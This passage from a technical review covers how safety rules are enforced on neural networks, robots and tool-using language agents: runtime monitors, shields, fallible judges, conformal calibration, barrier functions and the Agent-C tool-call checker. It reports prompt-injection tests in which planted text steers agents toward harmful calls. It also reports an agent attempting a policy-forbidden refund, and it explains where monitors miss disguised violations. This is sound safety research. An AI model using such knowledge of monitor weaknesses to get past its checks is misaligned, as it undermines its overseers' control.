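Changing the rules may require retraining the network. HardNet and Pi-net allow the rules to depend on the input, so a developer can change a limit without retraining if the training data covered similar cases. For a new kind of rule, the developer can replace the layer and keep the guarantee. But the rest of the network will have learned to work with the old layer, so the benefit of training the two together may be lost.

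Samples can also pile up on the boundary, as they do after a single projection. Training with the layer can reduce this, although vanishing gradients make it harder. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) proposes a layer that instead maps every point into the interior of a convex set. It also notes that researchers know less about how close networks with constraint layers come to the best solution than about their speed or feasibility.

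A general-purpose solver can make training very slow. *Alternating Differentiation for Optimization Layers* (2022) points out that differentiating the KKT conditions directly doesn't scale to large problems. Training with JAXopt on the 1,000-variable problems took Grontas and colleagues about 14 hours. On smaller problems, without a graphics processor, 25 passes through the training data took about ten minutes with cvxpylayers, another general-purpose tool, and 28 seconds with Pi-net.

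Faster layers often handle fewer kinds of rule. Grontas and colleagues used Pi-net to plan routes for up to 15 vehicles, with limits on position, speed and acceleration, but left out the rule against collisions between vehicles because it isn't convex. *HardNet++* (2026) handles nonlinear rules, but its method is proven to satisfy them only in the limit of infinitely many iterations, and under assumptions about how smoothly the violations vary.

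The rules may contradict each other for some inputs. If two shares must sum to 1 and neither may exceed 0.4, no feasible output exists. Min and Azizan exclude such cases by assumption. Pi-net's loop would still return two numbers that sum to 1, with at least one over 0.4. A system that uses such a layer therefore has to check the final output and needs a safe response for inputs with no feasible output.

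## Which rules can a check enforce, and what if the checker errs?

A program that checks a finished text can read all of it before releasing anything. But an agent's or robot's actions take effect one at a time, so a shield has to judge each action without knowing what will follow. Because of this, even a shield that never makes a mistake can't enforce every rule.

### Safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens within a finite number of steps and later steps cannot repair it.

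"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, and a monitor with two states can enforce it. In the first state, the monitor allows everything. Once the program reads a file, the monitor switches to the second state and stops the program if it then tries to send a message. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the monitor has to recognize them all.

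The rule "nobody has to wait forever for the printer" is not a safety property, because no finite run can break it. However long someone has waited, their turn could still come at the next step. Setting a maximum wait makes the rule a safety property. A monitor can enforce that maximum if it is counted in program steps, because it can stop the program before the limit is passed, but not if it is counted in seconds, because time passes even when the program is stopped.

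A monitor can't enforce rules against leaking information either, but for a different reason. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run.

### Monitors that change actions

Stopping the program is a crude response. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003; journal version 2005) also considers monitors that can drop individual actions or insert new ones. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the effect of any run that already obeys the rule.

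Suppose transparency means that the monitor must pass on each action of a valid run before it reads the next. If the program might attempt any sequence of actions, all these monitors then enforce exactly the safety properties, so being able to drop and insert actions doesn't let a monitor enforce any more.

The extra powers help when the monitor may output a different sequence with the same effect. In one of Ligatti and colleagues' examples, users must authenticate when they log in. An unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone, so the monitor drops the unauthenticated login. The user loses nothing if an authenticated login follows, and otherwise nobody has logged in improperly.

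### Actions that nobody can undo

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents whose tool calls are irreversible. Before each call, a shield allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray proves that a shield can enforce a rule soundly and transparently only if the rule is a safety property and the shield can work out, from the actions so far and the next one, whether the rule would be broken. When both conditions hold, blocking exactly the actions that would break the rule is enough. Letting the shield substitute calls or make random choices does not make any more rules enforceable.

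When the agent proposes a payment under the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", the shield can't yet determine whether the agent will confirm it. Blocking the payment interferes with a run that might have been valid, but if the shield allows it and no confirmation comes, the run has broken the rule and nobody can take the money back.

An edit automaton, which can both drop and insert actions, avoids this problem by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. This works only if the payment can wait. An agent that needs the payment receipt before it can confirm would be stuck.

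Developers can often replace such a rule with a safety property. A monitor can enforce "make no payment without prior approval" or "after a payment, do nothing else until it is confirmed", although under the second rule the agent can still stop without confirming. Likewise, in Schneider's example, a monitor can keep a seller from doing anything except delivering the service a customer has paid for, but it can't make the seller deliver.

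Ray's examples include a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, which needs only a running total per recipient and day, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. A third rule, which forbids emailing personal information to unapproved addresses, is also a safety property, but the shield needs a judge to decide whether a text contains personal information, and that judge can be wrong.

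A developer may also want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since rules that never block anything probably contain a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can always answer this if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, because such counters can imitate any computer program. An algorithm can always answer it if counters only go up, each is compared only with fixed limits, and each recipient's counters stay separate. Caps, quotas and revocations can all be written within these restrictions.

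### Why a mask faces the same limits

Building the rule into generation doesn't avoid the payment problem. A mask on the payment tool's name can't be used to tell whether the agent will confirm later, and neither can a filter on the completed call. A mask could force the agent to confirm immediately after paying, and a filter could do the same by rejecting every other call. But either would interfere with valid runs in which the agent does something else first.

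Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, find a related limit for filtering finished outputs. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks exactly the forbidden texts exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. No such algorithm exists for the rule "this program never deletes a file". A program can run any calculation and delete a file only if the calculation ends. A filter that judged every program correctly could therefore tell whether any given calculation ends, which no algorithm can do.

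Any filter that catches every file-deleting program must also block infinitely many harmless ones. Likewise, if a generator is restricted to harmless programs, there are infinitely many harmless programs it can never produce.

Checking a program's actions instead of its text removes the difficulty. A monitor can let the program run and stop it when it is about to delete a file, if the monitor sees every action and can intervene in time. The difficulty returns if the harm lies in content, such as a file that the program writes and another machine will run.

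The theorem is about the number of texts and doesn't show how often a filter will err in use. If output length is limited, the set of forbidden texts is finite, so an exact filter exists in principle, although no general method constructs it. Amer and colleagues also show that for any fixed distribution of outputs, some filter catches every violation and blocks valid outputs as rarely as you like. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises to filter programs perfectly by their behaviour, but it doesn't make a filter with a low measured error rate less useful.

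### How a 1% error rate can become 50%

With an exact checker, reject-and-resample releases only valid outputs, however rare they are. With a checker that sometimes accepts invalid outputs, the acceptance rate Z matters a great deal. Suppose the checker accepts a share t of valid drafts and a share f of invalid ones. Among accepted drafts, the valid share is

Zt / (Zt + (1 − Z)f).

The table uses a checker that accepts every valid draft and 1% of invalid ones.

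| Valid drafts (Z) | Invalid share of accepted drafts | Average draws until one is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 50 |
| 10% | 8.3% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1.01 |

In the top row, 100 of the 10,000 drafts are valid, and all of them pass. Of the 9,900 invalid drafts, 99 also pass, so about half of what the checker accepts is invalid. In the bottom row, all 9,900 valid drafts pass, along with only one of the 100 invalid ones. The checker's false-accept rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 to bring the invalid share of accepted drafts in the top row down to 1%.

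More draws can't improve the ratio. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that as the number of draws grows, the chance of ending with a valid output rises towards the share given by the formula but never exceeds it. At Z = 1%, a system that makes one draw usually releases nothing, and releases an invalid output 1% of the time. A system allowed up to 100 draws releases an invalid output 43% of the time.

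It therefore helps to raise the share of valid drafts before the check, by using a better model or by using masking to enforce whatever part of the rule a grammar can express. But the formula holds only if f stays the same when the drafts improve.

### Resampling programs until they pass their tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of checker errors using two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the checker and much larger sets of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the unit tests, a larger share were faulty when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, the share was so large that even unlimited resampling couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

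Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program one point and subtracted four for each faulty program that passed. With this scoring, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even though there was no penalty for the draws themselves. This is because the tasks with no passing program after a few draws are mostly hard ones, where Z is low, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be faulty. The faulty share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and they couldn't explain the difference.

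Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval data in October 2026 and measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the two studies measure different shares. A strong model's mistakes are presumably subtler and so pass more often, but it makes far fewer of them. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 20%, the formula would give 3.3% and 5.7% as the shares of passing programs that are wrong. That gap is much smaller than the difference in accuracy suggests. Because f varies between models, a developer who changes the model has to measure the checker's error rate again.

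Asking several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges. On competition mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine randomly chosen ones raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers, so the mix of accepted answers hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single verdict did, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

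A checker can also do harm by rejecting good work. In another of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt each. When a language model had to approve each fix first, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

### Missed violations and false blocks

A shield with a fallible judge can miss a violation by allowing a forbidden action, or make a false block by stopping a permitted one. The judge gives each action a risk score, and the shield blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

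Each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and these pairs form a frontier. Ray derives it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. The best rule blocks the actions whose evidence is most typical of violations relative to permitted actions. No combination of thresholds, votes or wrappers using the same evidence can do better.

Ray checked the theory on a simulated judge whose scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for permitted actions and on 2.5 for violations, both with a standard deviation of 1. Its frontier is easy to calculate:

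| Missed violations | Lowest rate of false blocks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

Longer tasks require a lower miss rate at each step. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the judge's errors are independent, and the developer tolerates a 5% chance that any violation gets through. If every proposed action were a violation, the shield could miss only 0.26% of violations, and to achieve that it would have to block 62% of permitted actions. If one proposed action in a hundred were a violation, it could miss about a quarter of violations and would block only 3% of permitted actions. The share of proposed actions that are violations matters as much here as it did for resampling.

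Better evidence can make a checker more accurate. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, one prompted by the user and the other by an untrusted document. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than guess which is which. When judges also saw where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked 96.7% of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half, but one with 3 billion made little use of the information and ranked only 56.1% correctly.

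Real judges do worse than the simulated one. Ray had 23 of them score 97 ordinary user requests and 35 harmful goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. The chance that a harmful goal scored higher than an ordinary request ranged from 66% to 86%, compared with 96% for the simulated judge. The judges saw only the instructions, without the context a deployed shield would have, so these figures may understate how well they can tell the two apart.

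### When blocking changes what the agent does next

The frontier assumes that the shield's decisions don't affect later proposals. An agent whose action fails, however, often tries something else.

Ray gives an example with two agents that each propose up to two actions. The judge's score is the same for every action, so the shield can't use it to tell violations from harmless actions. Each agent's first action is a violation half the time. If the shield allows it, the second action is always harmless. If the shield blocks it, agent A proposes a harmless second action, while agent B proposes a violation half the time. To prevent every violation, the shield must block both agents' first actions and agent B's second. On average, it then blocks 0.5 harmless actions per task for A and 1 for B.

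Without a shield, the two agents produce identical records and judge scores, so developers cannot tell from this data which frontier applies. They have to test with the shield on.

If the agent's reactions are fully known and the possibilities are few, a linear program can calculate the new frontier. Here the shield does better if it remembers earlier scores. In one of Ray's models, the second proposal always gets the same low score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked first proposal scored high and 2% of the time if it scored low. With a 5% limit on unsafe tasks, a shield that remembers the earlier score blocks 0.55 permitted actions per task, compared with 0.86 for one that uses only the current score and the step number.

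Ray also ran a real agent through 949 tasks in which planted text tried to steer it into harmful actions.

| Shield's judge | Harmful goal achieved | User's task completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 25.4% | 0% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 3.2% | 24.3% | 12% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 0.4% | 18.0% | 78% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge prevented most of the harm but also blocked most calls. The 7-billion-parameter judge's improvement was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the harmful goal succeeded in 29 tasks only without the shield and in 22 only with the 7-billion-parameter shield. Ray takes the 22 as proof that blocking can lead an agent into harm it would otherwise have avoided, but random variation between runs could account for some of them.

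### What conformal calibration certifies

A developer rarely knows the frontier but can choose a threshold from examples. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee:

1. Collect n known violations and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the miss rate τ that you are willing to tolerate and compute k = (n + 1)τ, rounded down.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is zero, block everything.

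The guarantee assumes that future violations resemble the collected ones, so that a new violation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the threshold is the kth-lowest of the n collected scores, a new violation scores below it with probability at most k/(n + 1), and k is chosen so that this is at most τ. The bound holds for any judge, however inaccurate. With 99 examples and τ = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

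With 18 examples or fewer, k is zero at that level. Ray ran into this problem with the AgentDojo data, where half of the 35 harmful goals was too small a sample for a 5% target, so all 23 shields had to block everything. At a 10% target, the shield with Gemma-2-9B as its judge missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless requests. A certificate limits only missed violations, so a certified shield can still block most harmless requests.

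For a task with 20 steps, Ray divides the tolerated risk by 20, so a 5% limit for the whole task becomes 0.25% per step. Calibrating to that limit requires at least 399 example violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the risk but requires future tasks to resemble the recorded ones.

The certified rate is also an average over possible sets of examples, so the actual rate with a threshold from one set can be worse. If blocking changes the agent's later proposals, the examples have to represent those proposals too. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attempts to fool the judge, because disguised violations no longer resemble the examples.

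### When no efficient filter exists

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no amount of engineering can make a checker's errors negligible if time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working in parallel.

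The main theorem is about filters that read prompts. A model can exist for which no significantly faster filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. This holds even if the filter can query the model during training, but it assumes that the filter can't see the model's internal workings and that the innocent prompts are varied. A second theorem is about filters that read outputs. For a suitable model and definition of harm, no efficient filter can recognize the harmful outputs, even if it uses more computation than the model.

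Both theorems establish that such cases exist, and the proofs construct them deliberately. In the second, harm is defined in a way that no efficient program can evaluate. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they conclude that filters outside a model can't make AI safe in general. The theorems support this conclusion as a warning against relying on filters for an untrusted model, but they don't show that filters fail for the models people use. They also don't apply to rules with a fast, exact checker, such as a data schema or a limit on a robot's speed.

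## How are robots and learned controllers kept within safety limits?

A robot's shield needs more than a list of forbidden states, because the robot can avoid every state on the list and still reach a point where all its remaining actions lead to an accident.

### Lasting feasibility

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a wall 45 metres away. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its controller picks a new braking rate every half second. At speed v, the car needs at least v²/10 metres to stop. That is 40 metres here, so it has 5 metres to spare.

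If the controller keeps the speed constant for half a second, the car moves 10 metres and hits nothing. But the wall is now 35 metres away and the car still needs 40 metres to stop, so even full braking ends in a crash at 7 m/s. A shield that checks for collisions only in the next half second would allow this.

The shield must instead keep the car in the set of states where the distance to the wall is at least v²/10. From any state in this set, some action keeps the car in the set, so it can stay safe forever. This property is called lasting feasibility, and control engineers call such a set control invariant. At 45 metres, the controller must brake at 2.43 m/s² or more to stay in the set.

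Masked decoding applies a similar test when it allows only tokens that can still lead to a valid ending. A robot, though, must have a safe way to continue however its surroundings respond.

### Computing a shield as a game

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield for such an agent before it starts learning. They treat safety as a game in which the environment can make any move a simplified model permits, and the agent then responds. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in the winning region, the states from which it can avoid a violation whatever the environment does.

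One example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw up to 1 litre per second, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. The program derived the 93-litre limit itself and built the whole shield in under a second.

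Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could force a violation after that action. Shielded agents learned faster in most of the tests. In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed.

### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields by how they handle unsafe actions. Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or a fixed failsafe, and projection swaps it for the nearest safe one.

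If the car's controller proposes not to brake at all, these methods have different consequences:

| Intervention | Braking rate | Spare distance after half a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −5 m |
| Projection | 2.43 m/s² | almost 0 |
| Random replacement | 2.43 to 5 m/s² | 0 to 5 m |
| Failsafe replacement | 5 m/s² | 5 m |

Projection changes the action least but uses up nearly all the spare distance, so the car must then brake almost fully. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments, where a few projections in a row left the agent with very little choice of action.

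The methods also distort the agent's choices differently. As with generated samples, projection concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe set, while failsafe replacement concentrates it on one action. With a finite list of actions, masking gives the conditional target for each decision, which is the agent's original distribution conditioned on safety. As with tokens, it generally doesn't give the conditional target for whole sequences.

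For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking rescales the full range of actions to fit a safe range with the same centre. This can exclude many safe actions. The car's full range is 0 to 5 m/s², centred on 2.5, so the mask would allow only 2.43 to 2.57 m/s², and at the next step it could not produce a safe range.

The comparison covered two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. No shielded agent broke a safety rule. The table shows the trained quadrotor controllers' average rewards; values closer to zero are better. TD3 and PPO are standard learning algorithms.

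| Method | TD3 | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −0.90 | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Masking | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Random replacement | −0.19 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Failsafe replacement | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Projection | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.34 |

Without a shield, the first two controllers had violation rates of about 95%, so shielding improved both safety and reward. The third had no violations in this test, and every shield lowered its reward. Replacement did best on average over the five algorithms, but the ranking changes from column to column, and two small tasks aren't enough to show which method is best in general.

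Penalizing the agent whenever the shield changed its action gave the best average results for both replacement and projection. The shield must stay on after training because the agent may still propose unsafe actions.

### Deadlines and fallback actions

A robot can also use reject-and-resample, but only until its next command is due. In a robot test by Gadginmath and colleagues, the controller needed a new plan every 100 milliseconds, and a diffusion model took 47 milliseconds to produce one. That leaves time for two draws in sequence. If each draw independently has a 90% chance of being safe, both will be unsafe 1% of the time, or about once every ten seconds. Drawing more plans in parallel makes this less likely but can't guarantee a safe plan by the deadline.

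A moving car that receives no command keeps moving, so a shield can't just reject an unsafe action the way a chatbot declines to answer. It needs a fallback that it has already verified. Krasowski and colleagues describe one approach for predictive controllers, which is to accept a plan only if it ends in a set of states where the robot can remain safe. If the solver later fails, the robot follows the rest of the last accepted plan. Projection also needs a fallback, because small numerical errors sometimes left its solver without a solution.

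Stopping is not always a safe fallback. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) warns that emergency braking can itself be hazardous in dense traffic.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It limits how fast the system may approach the boundary:

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all. For h to qualify, every safe state must offer an action that meets this condition.

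For the car, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall. Braking at rate b makes h fall by v(1 − b/5) metres per second. With α = 1 and 5 metres to spare, h may fall by at most 5 metres per second, so the car must brake at at least 3.75 m/s². A controller can find the smallest change that makes a proposed action meet the condition, which is a form of projection. Finding a suitable h is the hard part, especially when obstacles move.

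### The constricting-tube sampler

Gadginmath and colleagues apply barrier functions to the denoising steps of a diffusion or flow-matching model. The initial noise usually breaks the rule, so they relax the rule at first and tighten it as sampling proceeds:

1. Draw the initial noise and measure its violation. Add a relaxation ε to h that is large enough to make the noise acceptable.
2. At each step, compute the model's proposed update and draw its random noise.
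3. Add the smallest correction that keeps h + ε from falling too fast.
4. Reduce ε on a fixed schedule that reaches zero at the last step.

The relaxed feasible set, where h + ε ≥ 0, narrows to C as ε falls to zero. If h + ε starts at zero or above and each step keeps at least a fixed, non-negative fraction of it, it never becomes negative. The final sample therefore satisfies h ≥ 0 and lies in C. This proof doesn't require C to be convex.

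The robot test used Push-T, in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block into position. The rule limited how sharply the planned path could bend on average. Over 100 episodes, the ordinary diffusion model broke the limit an average of 14 times per episode, and the constrained sampler never did. Both had an average reward of 0.92, but the constrained sampler took 63 milliseconds per plan, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. The test didn't cover collisions, which would require a model of how actions move the robot and the objects around it.

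### Does the guarantee cover the algorithm?

The theorem assumes that every correction satisfies the exact condition on h + ε. The algorithm instead solves a linearized version, which treats h as a straight line over each step. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no uniform bound on how much violation can accumulate.

A linearized safety condition can miss a violation. Suppose a point must stay inside a circle of radius 1, so that h = 1 − x² − y² must stay at or above 0. The point is at (0.9, 0), with no relaxation left, and the model proposes moving it by 0.5 in the y direction. To first order, h doesn't change in that direction, so the linearized condition is met and triggers no correction. The point lands at (0.9, 0.5), where h is −0.06. Smaller steps reduce such errors, but only a final exact check rules them out.

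All the final samples in their experiments were feasible, which is good evidence that the method works on those tasks but not a proof for the algorithm they ran.

The paper's bound on distribution shift has a more serious problem. The bound limits the KL divergence of the constrained distribution from the model's original one, using the average squared size of the corrections. The proof treats each correction as a fixed shift of a Gaussian, but the algorithm chooses the correction after the noise is sampled. Once the noise is known, the next point is fully determined, so the correction can't be treated as a shift of a Gaussian.

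A one-step example shows that the bound can fail. Suppose the model draws a number from a standard normal distribution, and the smallest correction moves every negative number to zero. The average squared correction is 0.5, so the formula gives a bound of 0.25. But half the samples are now exactly zero, a value that had probability zero under the original distribution, so the true KL divergence is infinite. The claim that the smallest correction minimizes a bound on the distribution shift depends on the formula being a valid bound, but the feasibility theorem does not.

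### SafeDiffuser and D-SafeMPC

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already applied barrier functions to denoising. Its basic version pushes each point of a planned path towards the safe set and keeps it there once it arrives. This can trap points against an obstacle, as projection can, so two variants relax the rule early in denoising. One tightens it on a schedule, much like the constricting tube.

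In a maze, SafeDiffuser reduced violations to about the size of rounding errors. The average task score fell from 1.02 to between 0.76 and 0.81, although scores varied widely. The time per denoising step rose from 0.007 to about 0.107 seconds. In a simulated manipulation task, enforcing the joint limits raised the reward from 0.65 to 0.93, perhaps because it prevented collisions.

Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *D-SafeMPC*, combine barrier-guided denoising with model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead using a model of the robot's motion. The controller refines the path at every denoising step, so the path also accounts for what the robot can physically do. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods in simulations with fixed and moving obstacles, and also tested the method on a real robot arm.

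### A safe plan is not yet safe motion

The barrier condition in SafeDiffuser applies from one denoising step to the next, while the robot moves in physical time. *PC-Diffuser* points out that such a method doesn't certify the safety of the path the robot actually follows. The finished plan may avoid every obstacle and still require a turn the robot can't make. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between planning and control, and suggest a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions to keep the robot safe between the planned points.

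Even a controller that accounts for motion depends on the accuracy of its model. If a wet road reduces a car's maximum braking from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40. A shield that still assumes 5 m/s² would classify the car as safe at 45 metres, but even with full braking from there, the car would crash at 6.3 m/s.

The usual remedy is to plan for a range of conditions that includes the real ones. A shield that assumed braking of only 4 m/s² would have required the car to slow down earlier. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover every relevant disturbance and the sensors to be accurate within known limits. With a wider range, the guarantee holds in more conditions, but the shield blocks a larger number of useful actions. A shield that is too cautious may leave a car standing at the roadside.

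Alshiekh and colleagues' proof also holds only if the environment behaves as their model assumes. If it does something the model excludes, the game counts as won by the agent, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds. Some guarantees are also deliberately narrower than "no accidents". Under passive safety, a collision that another road user makes unavoidable doesn't count as the robot's violation.

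## How are tool-using language agents kept within safety rules?

A language agent acts by calling tools, such as functions that look up orders or issue refunds. Unlike a moving car, most software agents can wait while a shield checks a call, so the shield can reject the call and let the model try again.

Tools often don't enforce the operator's policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies an airline agent built on GPT-4o mini, an older small model. The agent's cancellation tool would cancel any existing booking, even if the airline's policy didn't allow it. In 78% of the agent's failed tasks, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

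Most of the studies below use τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench. In these benchmarks, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, the agent must follow a written policy, and a program compares the final database with the correct one.

### Authenticating before reading an order

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a shield for rules about the order of tool calls. One of the shop's rules is that the agent must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. For customers who identify themselves by email, Agent-C translates the rule into a logical formula, which in simplified form is

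∀t: tool(t) = get_order_details → ∃t′ < t: tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_email and output(t′) = owner(order(t)).

In words, the agent may read an order at step t only if it looked up the customer at an earlier step t′ and that lookup returned the order's owner.

In one test, a customer called Sofia Li asks to return a camera. The agent's shield was DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against a written policy. It let the agent read her order and disclose the details without authenticating her. Agent-C handles such a call differently:

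1. The model proposes get_order_details with the order number.
2. Agent-C looks up the order's owner and adds the proposed call to the trace, its record of all calls and results so far.
3. It passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together.
4. Here they can't, because the rule requires an earlier identity check and the trace contains none. Agent-C discards the call, and the model generates another.
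5. If the model now asks for an email address and looks up the customer, Z3 finds no conflict and the lookup runs. Once it has returned the order's owner, the agent may read the order.
6. If the model uses up its retries, Agent-C issues a harmless error call, which puts an explanation into the model's prompt for the next turn.

A call runs only if the Z3 solver confirms that the trace and the rules are compatible, so a timeout after two minutes also blocks the call. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complied with the rules before a released call, it still complies afterwards.

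Agent-C treats a session as compliant as long as some permitted continuation exists. It therefore can't enforce the rule "after opening a file, close it", as the enforceability theorems predict. If the agent stops with the file still open, Agent-C only marks the session as ended in error.

### Backtracking and resampling

With open-weight models, Agent-C controls generation directly. The model writes the name of the tool and then its arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C returns to the start of that argument. It runs Z3 only when the call is complete, and if Z3 finds a violation, Agent-C returns to the start of the call. With closed models, Agent-C receives and checks a whole call, and if the call fails, it sends the whole prompt again.

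Both modes therefore apply the safety rules to finished calls, and both give the same guarantee. Kamath and colleagues compared them directly on Qwen3-8B:

| | Shop, backtracking | Shop, resampling | Airline, backtracking | Airline, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no rule broken | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tasks completed | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Input tokens | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
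| Output tokens | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Discarded output tokens | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

The token counts are averages per use of the agent. Backtracking clearly saves tokens, but it completes only about six more of the 115 shop tasks and one more of the 50 airline tasks. The model also ran at temperature zero, which suits resampling badly, so resampling may waste fewer tokens at a higher temperature.

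### What 100% conformance means

Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the stated policy throughout. Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised it from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These averages include 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. On the ordinary tasks, the models broke fewer rules to begin with:

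| Model and tasks | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Completed alone | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. In the paper's summary, the completion rate rises from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, but these figures don't follow from the detailed results. Averaged over the 165 ordinary tasks, the detailed results show a gain of about three points for each model, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

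Kamath and colleagues turned the policy into formal rules, enforced those rules, and then checked the finished traces against the same policy. The perfect conformance score therefore shows that the software works as the theorem predicts, but not that they understood the policy correctly.

The measure of harm is more independent because it uses a handwritten list of malicious calls for each adversarial task. Without Agent-C, Sonnet carried out the malicious calls in 5 of 17 shop tasks and 2 of 17 airline tasks, but it carried out none with Agent-C. In one shop task, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card that paid for the order. Sonnet on its own attempted the refund, although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human.

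Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, an earlier rule language. An AgentSpec rule names the calls it applies to, a condition to test, and what to do if a call violates it. With Qwen3-32B in the shop, Agent-C had 100% conformance and 53.3% completion, compared with 84.1% and 37.4% for AgentSpec. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher completion, 38.7% against 35.8%, but only 79.3% conformance. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones.

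### MENTOR: telling the agent what it may do next

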